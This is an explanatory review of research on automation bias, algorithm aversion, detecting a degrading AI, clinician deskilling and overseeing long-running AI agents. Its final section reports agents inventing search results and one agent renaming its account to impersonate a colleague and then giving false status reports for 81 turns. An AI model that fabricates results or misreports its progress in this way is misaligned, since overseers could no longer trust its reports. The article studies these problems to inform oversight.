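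These figures do not show whether the pilots failed to look at the other instruments or looked but trusted the checklist more. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias when the person has taken in that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

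In a 2017 experiment cited for the weak form, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

The strong form is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates to consult. The experts abandoned their own earlier assessment for the AI's in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. They replaced a wrong assessment with a better one in 29 cases and a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other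 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates.

But the experts may have forgotten their first assessments after two weeks, and some would have changed their minds on a second look even without an AI. The 38 reversals are therefore weak evidence that people discount what they have just seen. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Volunteers studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate in a game, and then received advice from an AI, advice from a human expert, or no advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when an AI's advice encouraged them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

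Deferring to a better judge can be rational. If an AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with a doctor, she does best by always accepting its answer, even though she will sometimes abandon a correct one. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds the machine's real reliability, however unsure of herself the person feels. By that test, a few bad outcomes don't prove bias, because even the best policy produces some. Switching to the AI's answer hurt Rosbach and colleagues' experts slightly more often than it helped them (38 times against 29), but that difference could easily be chance.

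### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors accept bad advice from a chatbot even when they are free to ignore it and have been trained in its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half the physicians the unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors planted in three of the six.

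About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

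These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. However, no group worked without a chatbot, so part of the loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped, only that it did not give full protection.

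*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a different chatbot in real care, found less cause for concern. To check whether physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments directly, the researchers tried to classify clinical notes by whether the physician had received its help. They did little better than chance, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about whether a physician would catch an occasional error, because a few wrong diagnoses among many notes would hardly affect the test.

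### The first answer pulls on the second

People who do not adopt an AI's answer outright may still move towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring: an early piece of information has too much influence on the judgement that follows. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

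Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model to estimate how much the AI's figure and the expert's own earlier figure each influenced the expert's final figure. The two had nearly equal influence. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, though the expert's own figure still counted for slightly more. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct assessments more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their final figures were further from the truth.

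Moving towards advice is often wise. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average has half the variance of either one, so a weight of 0.5 is ideal. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study did better overall with the AI than without it. But people can go wrong by giving bad advice the same weight as good advice. Suppose the true figure is 40% and a pathologist would have said 42%. If the AI says 70% and she gives it half the weight, she reports 56%, and her error grows from 2 points to 16. Because her figure is lower than the AI's, she may feel that she has corrected it.

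### Better AI can mean less effort

Checking also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turned this reluctance into a mathematical model. A recruiter receives an AI's recommendation and can either follow it or study the application herself. Studying it always gives the right answer but costs her effort, C. If P is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's output, she makes the effort only when

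C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

Outside that range, the AI leaves the recruiter with so little doubt that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose C is 0.2, good and bad candidates are equally common, and, to simplify, the AI only recommends or rejects. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she is 75% sure of its answer, so she checks everything and is always right. If it is right 85% of the time, she is 85% sure, so she checks nothing and is right only 85% of the time, which means the better AI has made their joint decisions worse. The recruiter is better off because she saves the effort of checking, but her employer has to deal with the extra mistakes. Accuracy would eventually rise again if the AI kept improving.

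Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired at their usual rates with a bonus for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability to deserve an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback on each. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

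| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The figures, except those for recruiters without AI, are estimates adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. The accuracy score takes confidence into account, so a confident right answer scores higher than a hesitant one.

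The paper offers only thin evidence for its best-known finding, that recruiters with the better AI performed worse than those with the weaker one. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the accuracy score was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments).

The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite show that the better AI made recruiters put in less effort. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% AI spent 10 seconds more, possibly because seeing the assistant make mistakes led them to work harder than usual. They didn't clearly open more sections of each application, the study's other measure of effort.

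Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters also read different descriptions of the two systems. One was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, the other as performing "well" and making "some". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the figures of 85% and 75%. He doubts that a replication would find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. If he is right about the wording, an employer might get the extra attention by describing a good AI more modestly instead of using a worse one.

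### Rare errors and the threshold for objecting

Even an attentive checker misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory, which began with the problem of picking out faint signals from noise, explains why.

Suppose a radiologist checks an AI's X-ray reports and forms an impression of how wrong each one looks. Wrong reports look worse on average, but a correct report on a blurred image may look suspicious, and a wrong report on a subtle fracture may look fine. The theory describes her impressions of correct reports as one bell curve and those of wrong reports as another. In this example, the curves have the same width and their averages are two standard deviations apart. She objects to a report when her impression of how wrong it looks passes a threshold.

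With a neutral threshold, halfway between the averages and one standard deviation from each, she catches 84% of the wrong reports and objects to 16% of the correct ones. If she raises the threshold by one standard deviation, to the average for wrong reports, she catches only 50% of them. The threshold is now two standard deviations above the average for correct reports, so she objects to only about 2% of those. She demands more evidence before objecting, but she is just as good at telling right from wrong as before, because the distance between the curves has not changed.

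Whether she should demand more depends on how common errors are. The table shows what happens in 1,000 reports.

| | Neutral threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **500 reports are wrong** | | |
| Errors missed | 79 | 250 |
| Correct reports flagged | 79 | 11 |
| **10 reports are wrong** | | |
| Errors missed | 2 | 5 |
| Correct reports flagged | 157 | 23 |

When half the reports are wrong, raising the threshold spares her 68 false flags but lets through another 171 errors. When 1% are wrong, it spares her 134 false flags and lets through three more errors. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

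threshold = d/2 + ln(β)/d

where β = (correct reports ÷ wrong reports) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a missed error)

Here d is the distance between the averages, and the threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average correct report. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1 when half the reports are wrong, 2 when about 12% are wrong and 3.3 when 1% are wrong. With 1% wrong, a threshold of 3.3 gives her the fewest mistakes overall, but she catches only about one error in ten.

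Missing a tumour is much worse than asking for an unnecessary second look. If it were 99 times worse, the neutral threshold would be right even if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time. But the radiologist's daily experience discourages her from objecting that often. At the neutral threshold, about 95% of her objections would be mistaken. She would usually find that out quickly, when colleagues confirmed that the AI had been right, but she might not learn about a missed tumour for months, if at all.

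Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a raised threshold rather than a loss of ability.

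An AI that improves puts its checker in the same conditions as these volunteers, although they were not checking a machine. Suppose the share of wrong reports the radiologist checks falls from 12% to 1%, and at each rate she uses the threshold that minimises total mistakes. She then misses about 9 errors per 1,000 reports instead of about 60, so patients are safer. But she catches only a tenth of the errors instead of half, and her check contributes very little.

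Carelessness, by contrast, moves the two curves closer together. Suppose the radiologist glances at each image instead of studying it, and the curves are then one standard deviation apart. With a neutral threshold, she catches 69% of errors and wrongly flags 31% of correct reports. Both figures are worse than when she studies the images, whereas raising the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Someone who objected to everything would get full marks on a test that counted only the errors caught, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

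### People also reject good advice

In some of the same experiments, people also often objected without good reason. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, and they confirmed this in practice rounds. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and each rejection was a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their answers only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which is too little if the adviser is as accurate as they are.

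Experts show the same tendency. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions. This did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both come from the same image and a shadow in it could mislead both. A radiologist can therefore trust the AI too much when it agrees with her, even if she trusts it too little when it disagrees.

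Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, and it can be as deadly as automation bias. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this as a case of automation bias, because the operators followed the system's classification of threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

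How people respond to an AI can depend on what it recommends. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. Half the teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI.

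In the harsh version, teachers' own marks were further from the fair mark when they believed that an AI, rather than a colleague, had done the marking. The average distance was 1.58 points for the AI and 1.38 for the colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or about 22%. In the lenient version, the average distances were 1.81 for the AI and 1.93 for the colleague. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

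Teachers let an unfairly low mark stand more readily when it came from an AI than when it came from a human colleague, but they didn't do this with generous marks. Complacency can't explain this, because each teacher saw only one mark and the AI had no track record to rely on. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief in the AI's competence. That explanation is doubtful, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions.

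Deference to the harsh AI mark was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. If the pattern holds, an organisation that chooses its keenest AI users as checkers may end up with the people most likely to let the AI's errors through.

### What tips people towards each error

People are more likely to accept a wrong output when the system has a long, steady record and checking the output takes effort. According to a review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias also tends to be stronger when the system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case. People are therefore more likely to defer to an AI that writes "discharge the patient" than to one that marks an area of the image and gives a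 probability.

People are more likely to reject a system's good advice after they have seen it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms them. The timing of those mistakes therefore matters. If an AI performs badly on just one day in a radiologist's first week with it, she may ignore it for months, but if that day comes after a year of good results, she may not notice the errors.

People who are confident in their own judgement are also more likely to reject an AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues' experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone. This protects people from a bad AI but also means they benefit less from a good one. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters, for example, gained more than inexperienced ones from the 75% AI, but less from the perfect one. However, in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced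 pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission. A possible reason is that confident experts challenge recommendations they dislike, but can't do so when the system doesn't give one.

Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' study, but they cite other experiments in which it reduced it. People in a hurry may choose whichever option is quicker, whether that is accepting the machine's answer or ignoring it.

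Training may reduce both errors. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, where students learn about AI and military decisions, with 702 members of the public. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than the public's did. But the two groups also differed in ways other than training, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

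Finally, some people follow a machine's advice even when they doubt it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors in the United States who may attract scrutiny, and in the worst case lose their licences, if they prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a drug-monitoring system. Such a doctor may notice the machine's error and still let it through because objecting could harm her more than the error would.

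## Do people notice when a familiar AI gets worse?

Suppose a radiologist has used an X-ray AI all year and relies on it as much as its record justifies. If a new scanner then makes the AI less accurate, she has to realise that errors have become common and rely on it less, because catching the odd one is no longer enough to protect her patients.

### A heart-sound AI that failed in stages

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would realise this. Their 48 German-speaking participants included 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents (qualified doctors still working under supervision) and 18 final-year medical students, so more than three quarters were still in training.

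Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, viewed two pictures of each on a screen, and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI also gave a verdict on every recording. Participants had read that it was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with pictures of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. The procedure never gave participants the correct answers.

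Working with the AI, participants got 81% of the first ten recordings right, which was worse than the AI alone. They did better than the AI in every later set, but their accuracy fell, reaching 58% on the last ten. Half the participants answered each question once before they saw the AI's verdict. The accuracy of these unassisted answers did not fall significantly across the four sets. From the second set onwards it was higher than the accuracy people achieved with the AI, so the AI was now making their final answers worse.

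The AI was wrong about every recording in the last set, so participants would have got a perfect score by doing the opposite of what it advised. They still followed its advice 42% of the time.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing the decline. Neither professional experience nor self-rated skill with a stethoscope changed the main results.

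### Why answering first did not help

Answering before seeing the AI's verdict is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. It did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues expected it to. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. This gap may be due to chance, since scores varied widely among the 24 people in each group and the gap is less than two standard errors.

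A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that a disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings when working alone (an invented figure) and believes that the AI is right on 96%. If their errors are independent, she should expect to disagree with it on about 22% of recordings and the AI to be right in 86% of those disagreements, so it makes sense for her to defer to it. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 50%, they disagree on half the recordings, and she is right in 80% of the disagreements. She may notice that disagreements have more than doubled, but the same thing could happen if the recordings had become harder or she had lost concentration.

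The participants' ratings fit this account. On scales from 1 to 5, average confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust in the AI from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence fell sooner than trust. Among people who answered first, initial confidence was clearly lower by the third set, although their unassisted accuracy had not changed. Trust was not clearly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. The difference in timing is weak evidence for this, because participants rated their confidence ten times in each set and their trust only twice, which makes a fall in trust harder to detect.

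All participants went through the four sets in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The steady baseline makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for the fall in accuracy. But confidence may have fallen because people become less sure of themselves over a long session whatever the AI does. The study can't rule this out, because no group used an AI that stayed at 90% for all 40 recordings.

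The last set is especially hard to interpret because the AI's accuracy fell to zero when the sounds and pictures stopped matching. Someone who spotted the mismatch might have blamed the recording or the laptop. People's first answers in that set, based on the same mismatched material, were not clearly worse, so the mismatch probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify. It may still have changed how people treated the AI's advice.

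A real AI would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or fluctuating decline would probably be harder to spot. But a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, while these participants had only a recording and a few details such as age group and sex.

### Unfamiliar cases and misleading predictions

Conditions can also change for just some cases, as when a hospital that has treated only adults begins to admit children. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied how people handle cases unlike those in the AI's training data, known as out-of-distribution cases. They built simple models for three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying a person's profession from a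 short online biography.

The models learned only from defendants older than 25 in one task and 26 in another, or from biographies of at least 281 characters. For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten cases like those the models had learned from and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies. Half saw the AI's predictions as they worked. The table gives the accuracy of people who had no AI help and of the AI on the same cases.

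| | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with AI help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap generally narrowed on unfamiliar cases, partly because the AI was less accurate, but people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone.

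In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI about ten percentage points less often on cases unfamiliar to it. In the release task, they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. The same pattern appeared among participants who never saw the predictions, so it does not show that people can sense when an AI is less reliable. Those participants' judgements had less in common with the model's when the defendant was young. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly in all three groups who worked without seeing the predictions, but in only one of the three groups who saw them. Seeing the AI's answer may have drawn people towards it on cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

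With biographies, people tended to agree with the AI slightly more on the unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI because the short texts left them unsure. Some participants could change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. This did not make them less likely to agree with wrong predictions, though it led more people to call the AI's help useful in the tasks about defendants.

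*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports larger effects in a test that deliberately included strong, mediocre and poor AI predictions. In the test, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

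When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, even though some of these were routine cases that they handled easily on their own. The score rewarded high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients, so a loss of more than 100% presumably means that participants were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

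Notes that highlighted relevant data did not protect people from a misleading estimate, and notes shown without an estimate had a similar but weaker effect. Morey and colleagues conclude that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. If so, an AI that gets worse will go from helpful to hazardous while its users keep responding to it in the same way. A hospital that looks only at average performance could miss this while the misleading cases are still rare.

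### Doctors who could see the outcomes

Participants in the heart-sound experiment never saw the correct answers, so feedback might have solved the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors online and gave them immediate feedback on an AI that was wrong from the start. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

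The labels were irrelevant because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 other doctors, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First: "high" | First: "low" | Second: "high" | Second: "low" |
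|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the AI's labels looked accurate because doctors followed them. Doctors gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of that group should have recovered, against 48% of the "low" group. A doctor who only noticed which patients got better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in each group, and 70% of those recovered whichever label they had.

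In the second experiment, recovery was equally common among all patients, so differences in recovery could not explain why the doctors rated the drug differently in the two groups. However, judging a drug's effect requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated. In both experiments, doctors who gave the drug to more of the "low" patients also rated it as more effective for that group. Vinas and colleagues explain this as an illusion of causality, in which people who often see a treatment followed by recovery believe that the treatment caused the recovery.

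In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the doctors how reliable the AI had seemed. Those who rated it as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than others did, and neither did those with a better opinion of AI in general.

The doctors had some reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and no one had described the AI as experimental or warned them that it might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable, and that doctors with research training might do better. But deference explains the doctors' prescribing better than their ratings, which they gave after 60 outcomes. No group had unlabelled patients or labels from a human, so the experiments don't show whether the doctors deferred because the labels came from an AI.

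### How many cases would it take?

Even someone who counts errors carefully can miss a decline, because the number of errors varies by chance. Suppose the X-ray AI's error rate rises from 5% of reports to 10%. In 100 reports with known answers, the radiologist should find about five errors at the old rate and ten at the new one. If she concludes that the AI has got worse whenever she finds ten or more errors, she will be wrong about 3% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, but she will miss the doubling 45% of the time.

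To compare two periods with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of checked cases she needs in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

If she already knows the old rate precisely, about 185 checked cases at the new rate are enough.

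She can only use cases whose correct answers she eventually learns. If she handles 40 reports a day and learns the answers for four of them, collecting 185 checked cases takes 46 working days. Over that time, the AI makes about 90 more errors than it would have at its old rate. If nobody measured the old rate, she needs 430 checked cases from each period, which takes about ten months of work in total. Twenty radiologists pooling their results would have 185 checked cases within three days. This is one reason Schlicker and colleagues consider hospitals and developers better placed than a single doctor to detect a malfunction.

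Even this assumes that feedback arrives promptly and covers a fair sample of cases. She often learns of a missed tumour late, and may never hear about it if another hospital finds it. The reports that colleagues check are often ones that somebody already doubted, so confident errors are likely to be missing from her sample.

She also has no comparison group. If the AI reads all her patients' scans, she can't see how similar patients fare without it, or whether the AI still works well on a different scanner. A rise in errors might come from a fault in the AI or from a winter with many difficult cases.

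The AI's accuracy fell much more in the heart-sound experiment, and participants could have noticed the drop within ten cases if they had known the correct answers. The AI made four errors in the second set of ten, and an AI with 96% accuracy would make four or more errors in only about one in 2,300 such sets.

Without any answers, the radiologist could still count how often she and the AI disagree. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is her own, each report has only two possible verdicts and their errors are independent, then

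share of disagreements = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)

If she is right 85% of the time and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the share of cases on which they disagree rises from 18.5% to 22%. The formula for n then gives about 2,060 cases in each period, or roughly ten weeks of her work, provided she records her own verdict on every image before seeing the AI's. A rise in disagreements would show that something had changed, but she would have to find out what.

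### Does the checker's own skill last?

All of this assumes that the radiologist's own accuracy stays the same. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Bainbridge predicted such a loss for plant operators in 1983, but the few measurements in medicine are recent.

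The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

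Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found no fewer advanced adenomas or cancers, though both were too rare for a reliable comparison.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, differences in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible alternative explanations. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it's unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients went without AI. However, some differences between the patients should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. For example, the later group contained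 more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas.

In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable. But the pattern could also be due to chance, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three even if nothing has changed.

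Researchers also disagree over whether such a fall would amount to a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool reliably does one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. For example, they might search less intently for growths and take more care to bring the whole bowel wall into view. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating". They also point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

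A later trial in Norway found no clear loss in the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

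| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, though some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

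The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the doctors' unassisted work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's markers may search less actively for a time and recover once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial was also smaller than it needed to be. The researchers planned on 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 35%, but the formula for comparing two periods gives about 1,370, and neither group reached that number in any phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

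In a third study, doctors worked both with and without AI for three years. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the team that ran the study, reports that detection without AI held up, with no evidence of lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

If such losses do occur, they also make it harder to notice when the AI gets worse. Suppose the radiologist's own accuracy drops from 85% to 75% while the AI's stays at 95%. Disagreements rise from 18.5% to 27.5%, a bigger increase than when the AI's error rate doubled, and she could easily blame the AI for her own decline. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 90%, disagreements rise by only another 2.5 points. She would need about 5,100 cases in each period to detect that change, compared with 2,060 if her own accuracy had stayed at 85%.

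## Can people oversee AI agents that do long pieces of work?

A radiologist who checks an AI's verdict has the image in front of her, but a programmer who gives an agent an afternoon's work gets back a changed program and a short summary. The agent may have opened dozens of files, run commands, read error messages and revised its plan along the way. The programmer could read the full record, but that might take as long as writing the program.

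*Staying on Task* (2026) gives an example from accounting. An agent compares 20,000 lines of invoices with purchase orders. For each line, it looks up the supplier's terms, calculates an adjustment and updates the ledger. If the final ledger is wrong, the result alone does not show whether the agent used the wrong terms, miscalculated, left out an invoice, or slipped by one line and put every later adjustment in the wrong place. The accountant may not even know the ledger is wrong unless she has something to compare it with.

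### Errors that start early

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error surfaced was 67% of the run's length. In 42% of runs, the agents made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, they made something up, such as the result of a search they never ran.

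In one run at a simulated software company, for example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked on it during that time would have seen a plausible status report.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agents usually responded by changing the next step but keeping the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

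A language model labelled these runs, and its label was within one step of a human label in 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. It comes from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may fail differently.

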